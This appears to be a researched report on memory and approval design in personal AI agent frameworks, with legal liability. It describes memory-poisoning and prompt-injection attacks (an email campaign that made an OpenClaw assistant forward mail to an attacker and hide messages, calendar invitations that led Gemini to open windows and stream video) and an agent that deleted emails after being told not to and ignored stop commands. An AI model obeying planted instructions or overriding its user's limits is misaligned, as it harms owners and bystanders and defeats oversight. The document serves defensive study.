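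A framework can label each memory with its source when saving it. Each entry in OpenClaw's memory index has one of four origins: the owner, the agent, untrusted outside content, or the system. The model cannot write to the database column that holds this label, so a note that claims to come from the owner does not get the owner's label as a result. OpenClaw has also narrowed the gap in its tracking of turns that the owner starts. When a tool declares that its results came from the network, OpenClaw treats everything the assistant writes during the rest of that turn as untrusted. Results from a tool without this declaration do not trigger the change, so if the owner asks for the plumber's invoice, the label on the saved account number may depend on whether the mail tool's developer included the declaration.

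Whether to keep tradespeople's bank details at all is a matter of judgement, which Anthropic makes for users of its Claude apps but leaves to developers. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the apps never save financial account numbers, even if the user asks. This keeps out both a forged account number and the plumber's real one. Anthropic's *Memory tool* supplies only the commands for reading and writing notes. The developer's application carries them out, and Anthropic tells developers that stripping sensitive data, limiting file sizes and deleting old files "are your responsibility".

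Summarising can change what a note means. "The invoice gives this account" may become "the plumber's account is this", which sounds like established fact. A framework can keep the source label when it rewrites a note. OpenClaw does this in ordinary code when it merges notes, so the model never handles the labels. It also rejects a rewrite that would lose more than a set share of the existing entries. To choose what belongs in long-term memory, it ranks notes by signals such as how often the assistant has looked them up and on how many days they recurred. These are reasonable signs of usefulness, but the user may not want the assistant to keep every useful note.

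A framework can store each person's memories separately as long as it knows who is speaking. Mem0 files memories under a user, an agent or a single run, and Claude gives each project its own memory. OpenClaw lets a personal assistant draw on its other private conversations by default, but excludes group chats from this sharing. Its developers set that boundary per agent, so a couple who each write privately to the same assistant should check the setting that isolates direct messages. Separating memories by purpose is harder because a general framework has no list of the household's purposes. The sister's operation may be relevant to arranging hospital visits but not to a dinner invitation.

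For retrieval, OpenClaw searches its notes with a score that is roughly

relevance × 2^(−age in days ÷ 30) × importance

A note therefore loses half its weight every 30 days. If the plumber comes once a year, a dated note about him has less than a four-thousandth of its original weight by the next visit, unless the assistant has promoted it to long-term memory. The formula suits a programmer's current project better than household tasks that come up once a year.

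The label should still apply when the assistant acts on the note, even weeks later, so that a payment tool with FIDES-style rules can use it. A written reminder is much weaker, because OpenClaw's developers warn that memory can preserve the context of an approval but "does not enforce policy". A note to ask before paying new accounts therefore needs a matching rule in the permission settings.

Correction looks easiest in OpenClaw, where the owner can open the long-term file and change the number, but doing so can stop the assistant from using any of its long-term notes. OpenClaw's *Memory provenance and deletion* explains that OpenClaw keeps a fingerprint of the file, which an edit by hand does not update. The next time the assistant edits the file with its own tools, the fingerprints don't match, so OpenClaw marks the whole file untrusted and stops loading it automatically. A log message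 and a diagnostic command reveal the cause, but few laypeople would look there.

Deletion is the least complete step. According to Mem0's *Memory Expiration*, an expired memory disappears from searches but stays in storage, and by default nothing expires. Mem0's *Remove Memories Safely* describes a separate command that permanently deletes single memories, lists, or everything belonging to a user, agent or run. OpenClaw's forget command works on whole sessions rather than facts about a person. It removes the notes it can trace to a session, including notes that merge several sources, and prevents automatic processes from saving them again. It leaves the original transcript, untracked paraphrases, exports and other agents' notes in place. If the plumber asked the household to forget him, the owner would have to find the right sessions and then search the remaining material by hand.

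### Four designs compared

| | OpenClaw | Mem0 | ChatGPT | Claude apps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the notes | The owner, as text files and a database | The developer, or Mem0's hosted service | OpenAI | Anthropic |
| What the user can see | All the files, in any text editor | Whatever the developer chooses to show | A summary that may omit details | A list of everything remembered, by topic |
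| Control over what it keeps | The owner can exclude sources such as Gmail from automatic long-term memory | The developer writes instructions and categories | The user can switch memory off or use a temporary chat | Sensitive topics are off by default, and some data is never saved |
| After the user deletes a conversation | Notes may remain until the owner runs the forget command | The developer deletes the related memories separately | A separate saved memory may remain | Memories remain until the user deletes them |

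Hosted products spare users the work of maintaining files but give them less certainty about what remains after a deletion. OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* tells users who want to remove a fact to delete the saved memory, the chat where they first mentioned it, and every other source that contains it, such as a file or a connected app. OpenAI may keep logs of a deleted memory for up to 30 days. The "Don't mention this again" option reduces references to a fact without deleting its source, and users could easily mistake it for deletion.

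Anthropic's current design lists every memory, but deleting a chat no longer deletes the related memories. In the older version, which summarised past chats, deleting a chat also removed its contents from the summary. Now someone who deletes a chat about surgery must also delete the topic that Claude saved from it. A framework could offer to delete both at once.

### How often poisoning works

Dash and colleagues, most of them at Huawei Canada, built MPBench, a benchmark of 3,240 cases. In each case, an agent doing an ordinary task, such as handling email, read text containing an attacker's material. After the session, a judge model checked whether the agent's memory contained what the attacker wanted. If it did, the agent received a related request in a new session, and the judge checked whether the planted entry affected the result. The researchers tested OpenClaw and Hermes Agent with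 their default memory settings and the same model, GPT-OSS-120B.

| | OpenClaw | Hermes Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Stored the attacker's entry | 34% | 67% |
| A stored entry affected a later session | 17% | 65% |
| Both, averaged over the kinds of attack | 5% | 43% |

The last row is the product of the two rates for each kind of attack. Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to Hermes's design, in which Hermes saves to memory more readily and loads that memory into every new session. The same features make it better at long tasks, so a framework's developers partly choose the level of risk when they decide how much an assistant should remember.

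When given plausible false facts without an instruction to save them, OpenClaw stored them in memory 8 per cent of the time and Hermes 65 per cent. The best of the four prompt-injection detectors that Dash and colleagues tested caught 84 per cent of attacks with an obvious signal, such as an order to remember something, but only 43 per cent of those that read like ordinary information, as a forged account number would.

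The study is a limited guide to household risk. A single model ran both agents. In the email and web cases, the agent did not fetch the text itself; the researchers supplied it directly, labeled as outside data. They also excluded attackers who share an assistant's memory with its user, as a lodger might well do.

As with other attacks, success depends a lot on the model. In *Hidden in Memory*, Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tried to plant 700 false memories through documents such as news articles, legal filings and code, using one reusable attack text that a program had refined by trial and error. Some of the false memories concerned the user's preferences and beliefs, and others were meant to change what an agent did later. When the models managed the memory themselves, GPT-5.5 stored 99.8 per cent of the first kind and 91.5 per cent of the second, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored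 64.2 and 6.5 per cent.

When a later request was related to a planted memory, a separate memory manager retrieved that memory at least 90 per cent of the time. In agent tasks, models then acted on it in 60 to 89 per cent of cases. From the document to the later action, between 3 and 66 per cent of these attacks succeeded, depending on the model. The researchers also got 24 of 25 attacks to work on the live ChatGPT and Claude websites. Because they had chosen attacks that had already succeeded in the laboratory, this shows that the weakness exists in real products, but not how common it is.

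The software around the model also mattered. GPT-5.5 stored far fewer false memories when the researchers gave it the document format and memory tool of a Claude or Gemini assistant. They also tested an instruction, refined by a program, that told models not to save memories from outside documents. On Kimi K2.6, it cut the storage rate for false preferences and beliefs from 95.0 to 6.2 per cent, but an attack adapted to it raised the rate to 64.6 per cent. The instruction remained effective on Claude and Gemini. A framework that supports many models therefore cannot rely on the same instruction for each.

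Other studies report even higher storage rates. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) found that agents stored 98 per cent of planted entries on average. The only designs below 100 per cent were Mem0 and ExpeL, which rewrite text before saving it and so incidentally removed some of the attacker's content. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) attributes an earlier study's storage rate of over 95 per cent largely to idealised settings. None of these percentages measures a household's chance of losing money.

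### A blocked attack that stayed in the notes

An attack that fails at first can still poison an agent's memory. Walsh, in *Pwning OpenClaw and Other Agents with Prompt Laundering*, describes a test from early April 2026 on an OpenClaw assistant that ran GPT-5.4 and summarised the user's email every hour. IronCore Labs, which published the account, has an interest in the result because it sells security products and advertises one on the same page.

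Walsh's direct attempts to make the assistant forward private mail failed, and the assistant often told the user that a message looked like an injection. But it also copied claims from those messages into its daily notes, without the warnings. Walsh then sent emails over several days repeating the false claim that the attacker's address belonged to the user. It rarely took more than four messages to establish a claim. The claim reached the long-term files, which OpenClaw loaded into every session, and the assistant began to accept the attacker's emails as the user's instructions. It eventually forwarded new mail to the attacker and left the attacker's messages out of its summaries.

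The model had recognised the attack, but the framework did not store that judgement with the text. Walsh, playing the victim, deleted a suspicious email, but its contents stayed in the notes. The test covered one setup, and a user who read the hourly summaries closely might have become suspicious. Walsh expects assistants to be easier targets if they read mail without reporting on each message.

OpenClaw has since changed the relevant rules, and its *v2026.8.1* lists source-dependent memory and the forget command among the improvements. Scheduled sessions like Walsh's hourly summary no longer supply candidates for long-term memory, and repetition cannot promote an untrusted note. If an untrusted session edits the long-term file directly with the ordinary editing tools, OpenClaw stops loading that file automatically. As documented, these changes block the route Walsh used, though running the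 attack again on the new version would be better evidence. OpenClaw's *Provenance* states that the source rules do not guarantee protection against every poisoning attack. The rules also apply only to newly tracked material, so a false note from April could survive the update.

### Disclosure without an attacker

The assistant told the cousin about the operation even though no attacker was involved. Pulipaka and colleagues cite studies from 2025 and 2026 in which remembered facts appeared in settings where they didn't belong, influenced unrelated conversations and made assistants more likely to agree with the user.

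Their own experiment gives a rough idea of how often a memory manager retrieves irrelevant memories. When the new request had nothing to do with the planted memory, the manager still retrieved it in 3 to 8 per cent of conversations and 13 to 18 per cent of agent tasks. If an assistant carried out ten unrelated tasks a day, and each had an independent 13 per cent chance of retrieving the news of the operation, the news would enter the context on about three days out of four (1 − 0.87¹⁰ ≈ 0.75). The model would not necessarily disclose it, and the researchers planted these memories deliberately. But each unnecessary retrieval creates a risk, because the model can only leak what is in its context.

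The size of that risk depends on how the agent retrieves memories. Pulipaka and colleagues describe ChatGPT as placing all stored memories in the context, so only the model's discretion keeps the operation out of an email to the cousin. Mem0 selects memories by their similarity to the request, which doesn't help much here because a message about family news is very similar to a note about a sister.

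A framework could instead give each memory a list of who may read it, like the lists in FIDES, though somebody who knows the family would have to extend them. A remembered fact can also reach a search service without anyone sending a message, since ChatGPT, according to OpenAI, may use remembered details such as location or diet to write a better web search.

Facts about other people are the hardest case. Claude's memory covers the people in a user's life, and ChatGPT's can draw on a connected Gmail account, depending on the user's plan and region. Claude does not store sensitive topics by default, but Anthropic's examples concern the user's own health, religion or politics, and it is unclear whether something like a sister's operation would count. The sister can't check the user's memory settings herself. OpenClaw keeps its memory in plain files, so in a shared home the person who runs it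 can read what it noted about everyone else.

### Checks in the memory layer

Some developers propose checking each memory before the assistant uses it. *ElephantBroker* (Lupascu and Lupascu, 2026) describes open-source software that connects to OpenClaw and stores facts together with the evidence for them. Each fact has one of four verification states, and better evidence raises its chance of entering the context. The software also scans text for injections before storing it, and has a dashboard where people can browse memories and review requests for approval. In the household, an account number the user had confirmed would outrank one that appeared only in an email.

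Lupascu and Lupascu ran more than 2,200 software tests on the system, covering both single components and the whole program. These tests show that the software works as designed, for instance that a confirmed fact receives a higher score. They don't measure how often a poisoned memory gets through, which would require attacks like those in MPBench. The system is also designed for organisations with administrators and team leads, roles that don't exist in a family.

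Walsh suggests holding new memories in a queue until the user approves them. This would have exposed the false address, which only the user could recognise as false. It would also add more prompts for a household that may already be tired of them, so a framework might reserve the queue for facts that affect money, access to the home or other people. Pulipaka and colleagues found that simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity could usually distinguish documents with a planted memory from harmless ones. A framework that reaches its model through a company's servers normally can't see that activity, so the company would have to run the check.

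### Does caution make the assistant forgetful?

Automatic rules can discard information that a personal assistant needs to remember. A rule against storing untrusted text could exclude a dentist's new appointment, a friend's change of address or a plumber's account number, because all of these come from outside. Walsh would prefer to keep untrusted text out of memory, but concedes that an agent can't ignore half of every conversation or forget the documents it receives. Rules about sensitive topics cause a similar problem. Anthropic's *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it* gives the example of a gluten allergy, which Claude does not remember when it plans meals unless the user turns sensitive topics on.

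OpenClaw's developers reply, in effect, that a framework can set a doubtful note aside without deleting it. The untrusted account number stays in the index, labeled as outside content, and the assistant can find it by searching. It does not load automatically when the assistant starts work at six in the morning. If the user confirms the number and asks the assistant to remember it, the number can enter long-term memory.

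Setting aside doubtful facts is a good approach if the framework does it for individual notes. OpenClaw, however, stops automatically using its whole long-term memory file after one untrusted edit. An attacker who can't plant a false memory might still be able to make the assistant stop using the true ones.

Setting a note aside doesn't help the sister, because the assistant can still find it by searching. She objects to the assistant remembering her operation, whether or not the note is accurate. For cases like hers, a framework needs to delete the information from both the notes and the transcript, which OpenClaw's forget command does not do.

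## When an agent must stop before an irreversible or physical action

In February 2026, an OpenClaw agent trashed or archived hundreds of emails that its owner, Summer Yue, had asked it only to review. Yue is the director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. By her account on X, the agent had worked well for weeks on a small "toy" inbox, where it suggested what to archive or delete and then waited. She then asked it to go through her real inbox too, and added "don't action until I tell you to".

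Landymore's *Meta's Head of AI Safety Just Made a Mistake* describes Yue's screenshots, in which the agent then laid out a plan to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. She told it not to do that and then to stop, but it carried on. She could not stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and killed the processes.

The incident was exaggerated in later accounts. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes the researcher Kate Crawford telling a conference that the agent had deleted Yue's "entire inbox". Mail services usually keep trashed messages for some weeks, so Yue could probably have recovered many of them. There is no similar recovery period after an assistant pays a thief or unlocks a door.

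### Why the instruction failed

Yue blamed compaction, the summarising of older messages in a long conversation. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger it, and she wrote that the agent lost her instruction in the process. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* reports that Yue had already removed every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files but conceded that she might have missed one, which leaves some doubt about her explanation.

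The agent's own explanation doesn't establish whether Yue's instruction was still in its context when it deleted the mail. When she asked whether it remembered the instruction, it replied that it did and had violated it. But her question had just reminded it of the instruction, and a model can produce that reply in either case.

A controlled test makes her diagnosis more credible. In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave an agent tools to list, read and delete emails and asked it to suggest which emails to delete without deleting any. They let the conversation reach 100,000 tokens, had a model summarise it, and then sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorise deletion. In 100 sessions, the agent never deleted an email before compaction, but it did so afterwards in 30.

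The summary kept the instruction in only 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in 28 of the 75 sessions where the summary dropped the instruction and in two of the 25 where it kept it. When the researchers repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 of 100 sessions. Losing the instruction therefore explains most of the failures, but the agent can also ignore a rule it has just been given. The researchers tested only one model, the open-weight gpt-oss-120b, and stronger models may obey more often.

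Their wider tests also suggest why the toy inbox misled Yue. In one set of conversations, summaries kept up to about 90 per cent of such rules when the conversation was only 10,000 tokens long, but a smaller share as conversations grew. Across three kinds of long conversation, summaries kept 17 per cent on average.

Results from real sessions look better. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 44 sessions in which people worked with programming agents and found that summaries preserved 81 per cent of 269 user constraints. However, the summaries dropped 36 per cent of the instructions about how the agent should work, which would include "Ask me before you delete anything", compared with about 6 per cent of the requirements for what it should build.

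A framework can reduce the loss of users' standing rules in summaries without knowing anything about the application. Wang, Zhang and colleagues had a small model read only the user's messages, copy any standing rules into a separate list, and attach the list to each summary. This kept more than 90 per cent of the rules. Models then chose an answer that followed the rule over one that broke it 93 to 96 per cent of the time. That is a large improvement for a preference about writing style, but an error rate of 4 to 7 per cent is too high for rules that protect a bank account.

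### A word that runs in code

Yue wrote "Stop don't do anything" and "STOP OPENCLAW", but neither message worked. PC Gamer repeats another user's explanation that OpenClaw aborts its work when it receives the word "stop" alone. Tom's Hardware's *AI tool OpenClaw wipes the inbox of Meta's AI Alignment director* likewise reports readers saying that the plain word is hard-coded. Neither of Yue's messages matched it, so the model presumably received both as more text to weigh against its task.

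Code that looks for one exact word does the same thing every time, but it doesn't help someone who panics and types four words. A stop button on the phone would suit that person better, especially if it also cut off the agent's access to the mailbox.

The agent afterwards wrote a "hard rule" into its memory file to show a plan and get approval first. Tom's Hardware points out that text in that file survives compaction. But the rule is still only a written instruction, and the 13 sessions in the experiment show that such instructions can fail. A deletion tool that cannot run until the framework has recorded an approval doesn't depend on the model remembering or following the rule.

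### From a request to an approved action

A check of this kind runs between the model's request and the action. For the household assistant's 180-euro payment to the plumber, it would have five steps:

1. Classify the action by how hard it is to reverse, what it costs and whom it affects.
2. Pause before the payment tool runs.
3. Show the user the exact payee, account and amount.
4. Bind the user's answer to those details, so that it authorises nothing else.
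5. Run the payment once and mark the approval as used.

OpenClaw provides much of the mechanism for stopping an agent. Its *Plugin permission requests* explains how an add-on can use a hook to pause a tool call and ask the user. The add-on's developer writes a title of up to 80 characters and a description of up to 256, which should state the action, its target and the risk. The developer can limit the user's choices to "allow once" and "deny" where lasting permission would be unsafe. If nobody answers, OpenClaw blocks the call unless the developer has chosen otherwise.

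The framework therefore provides a way to stop the agent, but the add-on's developer decides when to use it and writes the description the user sees. "Pay plumber, 180 euros" fits into 256 characters but omits the account number, the detail that matters most in a forged invoice. For payment tools, the framework could build the description from the tool's arguments, so that developers could not leave out the account number.

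### Binding the approval

OpenClaw treats commands more strictly, rejecting a run if its details have changed since the approval. It also refuses to create an approval for a script when it cannot identify the one file to tie the approval to. *Guarded Commits* describes a more general design.

*Guarded Commits* (Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues, 2026) opens by describing how agents can separate approving an action from carrying it out. Before agents, the programmer who approved a change to shared code usually also held the login used to make it. Now an agent may hold the login while a person reviews the change on another screen, so the agent can act without waiting for approval.

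Their remedy is to take the credential away from the agent and give it to a small program, the commit adapter. When the user approves a payment, the system stores a record in a ledger to which it can only add entries. The record contains a fingerprint of what the user approved, calculated from its contents. The adapter calculates the fingerprint again just before paying and goes ahead only if

fingerprint(payment requested) = fingerprint(payment approved)

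If hidden text in a later email leads the model to change one digit of the account number, the fingerprints differ and the payment stops. If the user lowers the amount from 180 to 150 euros while approving the payment, this creates a record of the original, the edit and the result, and the adapter will make only the edited payment.

The adapter also checks that the agent went through the required approval before reaching the payment, and that the approval rules are the same version that applied when the task began. If the system reuses an earlier decision instead of asking again, the adapter checks that the circumstances match exactly and that the system has written a new record. An approval works only once. If the connection fails after the adapter has sent the payment, the retry carries the same identifying key, so a bank that supports such keys will not pay twice.

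Bindschaedler and colleagues tested parts of this on past data, converting 271,035 logged decisions from code review, translation and writing assistance into such records. The recalculated fingerprint matched in all 252,386 cases where the log contained the approved item. Their checker also correctly sorted 999 artificial plans by whether they had proper approval steps. The tests did not cover approval of live actions or whether an agent could obtain the credential.

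Their results on reusing past decisions bear on the "always allow" button. Reusing a decision only when the circumstances matched exactly avoided 0.9 per cent of code reviews and almost never contradicted the reviewer's decision. The same rule avoided 72 per cent of decisions in writing assistance, but more than a third of the reused answers differed from the person's choice. A broader rule that skipped review of "low-risk" translations went against the human decision in roughly 63 per cent of the additional cases it covered. A household that once let the assistant admit the cleaner may not want the same answer next month, even if the request looks identical.

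The design proves that somebody approved an action, but not that the approval was wise, and tired users approve dangerous actions. It also works only if the agent can't reach the credential. Bindschaedler and colleagues note that programming agents can usually reach the user's own credentials from the command line. A framework can include the ledger and the adapter, but they add little protection if the owner runs both under the same account as the agent.

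### Proof that the user authorised a payment

Payment companies face the same difficulty across several organisations, because a shop that receives an order from an agent can't tell whether a person wanted it. Google published the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) in September 2025 with more than 60 partners, including card networks and payment firms. It relies on mandates, digitally signed statements that software at another company can verify.

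When the user is present, the shop signs a cart that lists the goods and the price. The user reviews the cart on a trusted screen and signs it with a key on their device. The shop can then check that the order it fulfils is the one the user saw. A separate mandate, sent to the card network and the bank that issued the card, records that an agent took part and whether the user was present.

When the user is absent, a mandate signed in advance sets the conditions for a purchase, for example a replacement boiler filter for up to 40 euros by Friday. The agent can buy anything that meets those conditions. This is more flexible, but it also lets the agent buy from a dishonest shop whose offer qualifies. The signature proves which limits the user set, but a model that reads the shop's own web pages still chooses what to buy within them.

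In AP2, the shop, the wallet and the bank do the checks, and none of them has to trust the agent framework. The framework must still keep the signing key away from the model, because if the agent can sign for the user, a signature no longer proves that the user approved the purchase.

AP2 is better suited to buying from a shop than to paying a plumber who emails a bill and waits for a bank transfer. European law already requires something close to Bindschaedler's binding step for transfers. The code a customer uses to confirm an online payment must generally be tied to the specific amount and payee, with exceptions such as small sums and payees the customer has marked as trusted. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to compare the payee's name with the name on the account before a transfer.

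That comparison could catch the forged invoice if the name comes from the user. If the assistant copies both the name and the account from the email, a forged invoice that names the real account holder will pass the check. An application developer who knows this can have the payment tool take the name from the household's contacts.

### The calendar invitation that opened the windows

*Invitation Is All You Need!* (Nassi, Cohen and Yair, 2025) describes an attack on a home through Google's Gemini assistant. The researchers sent calendar invitations to their own accounts, with instructions to Gemini hidden in the titles. When the user asked about the week's meetings, Gemini's calendar component returned the titles, including instructions to wait until the user typed a word such as "thanks" and then use Google Home. When the user thanked Gemini, it opened the windows, switched on the boiler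 or turned on the lights in the researchers' apartment.

The delay mattered because Gemini's calendar component could not start another component directly; only the central planning model could. But the calendar component's output went to that model, so the instructions stayed in the conversation until the user's next polite reply triggered them.

Nassi and colleagues rated each attack with a method adapted from a car security standard. They scored the harm in four areas (money, daily operations, safety and privacy) and kept the worst score. They also scored how easy the attack was, based on factors such as the equipment and skill it required and what the user had to do, and used a grid to combine the two scores into a risk rating. They then rated the attacks again, assuming Google had deployed the defences they recommended.

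| Attack | Worst harm | Risk at the time | Risk with defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the windows | Privacy, critical | Critical | Medium |
| Stream video of the user over Zoom | Privacy, critical | Critical | Medium |
| Switch on the boiler | Safety, moderate | High | Low |
| Turn the lights on or off | Safety, moderate | High | Low |
| Delete a calendar event | Operations, minor | Medium | Very low |

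Ten of the 14 attacks were rated high or worse. A framework can't classify physical actions by reversibility alone, as the example of the windows shows. Anyone can close an open window, so the operational harm is minor, but by then a burglar may have climbed in or a stranger may have photographed the person inside.

The ratings in the last column are judgements, because the researchers did not attack a defended system. They assumed that beating the defences would take a specialist with a cluster of graphics processors, inside knowledge and long preparation. This gives an average ease score of 1.17 out of 3, just under the 1.2 at which "unlikely" becomes "moderately likely". One more point on any of the six factors would put the windows back at high risk. The competition in which people beat prompt injection defences by hand gives reason to doubt that attackers always need such resources,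 although if a defence asks the user to confirm an action, the attacker has to fool the user too.

Google received the findings in February 2025 and asked for 90 days to respond. In a statement printed with the paper, it described the scenarios as theoretical, though the researchers had recorded them working. It also reported several changes, which it validated through internal testing. These include better detection and wider use of confirmations, which now cover sensitive operations such as device control.

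*The Promptware Kill Chain* (2026) treats such attacks as a kind of malware and breaks the Zoom attack into stages. The calendar event gives the attacker access. A passage in it then persuades the model that it is now a "hyperlink opening agent", which extends what the attacker can do. The goal is the video stream. The attack skips the stage in which malware explores its surroundings, because the attacker had already written the target into the invitation. The analysis covers the 2025 demonstration and does not show how well Google's new confirmations prevent such attacks.

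### Who asks before the lock opens

Google Home lets the maker of any connected device decide whether to require a PIN before carrying out a command. When a user asks to unlock a door, for example, the lock maker's service can respond by requesting a PIN. Google's assistant then asks the user for the PIN and sends the command again with it, and the lock maker's service checks whether the PIN is correct.

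Home Assistant, open-source software that runs a home's devices from a computer in the house, gives a voice assistant access only to the devices the owner selects. According to its documentation, this keeps people from accidentally operating sensitive devices, such as locks and garage doors.

| | Google Home's PIN | Home Assistant's selection |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The device maker | The owner |
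| What it does | Asks each time | Hides the device from the assistant |
| Weak point | The maker may not request it | The owner may expose everything |

The household assistant needs access to the lock because its user wants to let the plumber in at three, so hiding the lock from it would not work. Requiring a PIN suits that request better. It would also reveal an attack like the one on the windows, because a user who had just written "thanks" would suddenly have to enter a code.

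The way an agent connects can undo either check. If a user types the PIN into the chat, it enters the model's context and may then be saved in the assistant's memory, where it would be available for the next request. A framework could prevent this by collecting the PIN on a separate screen and sending it straight to the lock. Home Assistant's device selection applies to its own voice assistant, but an owner who gives OpenClaw a general access key for Home Assistant also gives it access to the devices hidden from that assistant. Dai and colleagues found this problem, several routes to the same authority, in nearly every agent project they examined.

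### A lock is a lock

A framework's developers cannot know whether opening the front door at three in the morning is dangerous in a particular home. It may be routine where a nurse returns from a late shift or a carer arrives to turn a patient. If the framework required a code every time, the patient might have nobody to enter it. The end-to-end argument applies here too, and it is right about judging whether to open the door on a particular occasion.

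The developers can, however, identify a lock, because smart-home platforms already label devices by type. A framework doesn't have to guess from a tool's name, as the model in Yan's study did when it misjudged some of the tools. The list of devices that need approval by default can be short (locks, garage doors, alarms, ovens and heaters), and the requirement has little effect on homes that don't connect any. Under Microsoft's advice to consider side effects and reversibility, each developer has to work out the same list alone.

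Device type alone, though, is often not enough to decide whether an agent must stop. A smart plug may power a lamp, a fan heater or a machine that helps someone breathe, and only the household knows which. The direction of the action also matters, because locking a door is usually harmless and unlocking it is not, though locking it can leave a child outside.

The default therefore works best when the household can narrow it. The nurse's family could allow one person's phone to open the door between two and four in the morning, while every other request still needs a code. The framework supplies the type and the pause, and the household adds the exception. Code should enforce the exception as a setting, because a chat message such as "my wife comes home late, so let her in" can be lost in compaction or imitated by an attacker.

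A framework can avoid the need to stop before some actions by making them reversible. If Yue's email tool could only have moved messages to the trash, Yue could have restored them afterward, even without an approval prompt. Nassi and colleagues similarly recommend that an assistant report what it has done and offer a button to reverse it. Relocking a door does not undo someone's entry, so physical devices need a pause before acting more than mailboxes do.

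### People in the house who were never asked

An approval request goes to the user, who may be at work, but the action affects whoever is at home. If the user approves opening the door, a teenager alone upstairs has no say. The video stream in the Gemini attack would have shown everyone in the room, and the person whose account was hijacked may not have been there.

Other people in the home can't approve requests on the user's phone, but devices can warn them. A lock could chime before it opens, and a speaker could announce that the boiler is about to start. Nassi and colleagues suggest a countdown with a cancel button, though they leave it out of their risk ratings because it makes the user responsible for stopping the attack. For someone standing in the hall, a countdown at the door would be the only chance to stop the action. The lock or the application has to provide it, because a general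 framework has no information about where the speakers are or who is home.

A household could also require two people to agree before the assistant turns off an alarm or opens the door at night. *Guarded Commits* assumes one decision-maker for each approval and leaves joint approvals as an open problem. This gap is most serious when the person who runs the assistant is the danger. Someone who uses the heating, cameras or lock to control a partner will approve every prompt, and binding each approval to an exact action only ensures that the assistant does what that person approved. A manual control on the device that works regardless of what the assistant does protects the partner better than any prompt.

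### When waiting does the harm

OpenClaw treats an unanswered request as a refusal. This is right for payments, because a plumber can wait until evening to be paid, but wrong for emergencies. If a sensor detects water from a burst pipe at noon while the user is in a meeting, the kitchen floods while the assistant waits for permission to close the valve. Similarly, a resident who has fallen in the bathroom cannot approve unlocking the door for the ambulance crew.

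So the classification in the first step needs to include how much harm a delay could cause, which the framework can't supply. The framework can make the developer choose what happens to each action when nobody answers, as OpenClaw's permission requests allow. For example, the agent could close a water valve after a minute without an answer, but it could not open a door unless the household had decided to allow that.

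Fraudsters also fake emergencies. Anyone can write an email that tells the assistant to unlock the door because the building is on fire, and a model that makes exceptions for danger will also make them for invented danger. The emergency signal should therefore come from a smoke detector or a fall alarm, through a fixed rule of the kind home automation has used for years, with no language model involved. A false alarm would then unlock the door even if the house were empty, so the household has to decide in advance whether it is more worried about burglary or fire.

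## Who is legally answerable when a personal agent causes harm

If the household's rule is wrong and the door opens for a burglar, someone may want compensation. Framework documentation leaves most of the responsibility with developers and operators, but this rarely decides who pays. In the EU and California, liability depends more on who supplied the software commercially, who controlled it and what kind of harm resulted.

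The main rules take effect at different times:

| Date | What applies from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | EU AI Act: duties of companies that provide general-purpose models |
| 1 January 2026 | California: ban on the defence that an AI acted autonomously |
| 2 August 2026 | EU AI Act: transparency rules for systems that interact with people |
| 11 September 2026 | EU Cyber Resilience Act: reporting of exploited vulnerabilities |
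| 9 December 2026 | EU product liability: new directive, for products placed on the market after this date |
| 2 December 2027 | EU AI Act: high-risk rules for listed sensitive uses |
| 11 December 2027 | EU Cyber Resilience Act: most other duties, including secure defaults |
| 2 August 2028 | EU AI Act: high-risk rules for AI in regulated products |

### Software as a product

Under the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024), a manufacturer can be liable even if it was not careless. The injured person must show that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it. Software counts as a product whether it runs on the user's computer or in the cloud.

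Member states must put the directive into national law by 9 December 2026, and many are late. In early November, Eversheds Sutherland's *Same Rules; Different Routes* (2026) counted only Hungary and Croatia as finished and found no significant progress in 13 countries. Germany had already published its act on 27 October, according to A&O Shearman's *New Product Liability Act Promulgated* (2026). Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland still had no draft on 4 December. Private parties cannot bring claims against each other based on a directive alone, so people in countries that miss the deadline will have to rely on existing national law, which courts interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

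The 1985 directive still covers older products. Software complicates this because a company may update an assistant every week after releasing it. The new rules treat a substantially modified product as a new one. Unless product safety law sets another test, an update is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's first risk assessment did not foresee, and also changes or increases the risk. An update that lets a mail assistant unlock doors would probably qualify.

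The directive covers death, injury, damage to property and the destruction of private data. It does not cover purely financial loss or a breach of privacy, so it excludes payment of the forged plumber's invoice and a leak of bank statements. Deleted family emails could count, but not if the user can restore them at no cost.

For other losses, people depend mainly on contracts, data protection law and national liability rules. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but formally withdrew it in the second half of 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*).

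### Who counts as the manufacturer

A manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, has one made or puts their name on it. This includes a person who develops a product for their own use, which could describe the user who assembled the household assistant. But manufacturers are exempt if they never placed the product on the market or put it into service commercially.

The European Parliament and Council also excluded free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Publishing code in an open repository is not commercial in itself, and non-profit organisations are normally outside the rules. Supply becomes commercial if the supplier charges a price or takes personal data for purposes beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability.

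Under the directive, a company that uses excluded code in a commercial product is liable for defects in that code, but the volunteers who wrote it are not. If OpenClaw's code is non-commercial, a company selling a hosted version of it in the EU would be liable for OpenClaw's defects as well as its own. Free supply can count as commercial, but the directive does not settle whether it does when a company gives away a framework to attract customers to its paid services.

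The maker of a defective component is liable alongside the maker of the finished product. The component maker can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the finished product's design or from instructions it received. Someone who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it commercially is also treated as a manufacturer, but an owner who changes settings at home is not.

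### When an assistant is defective

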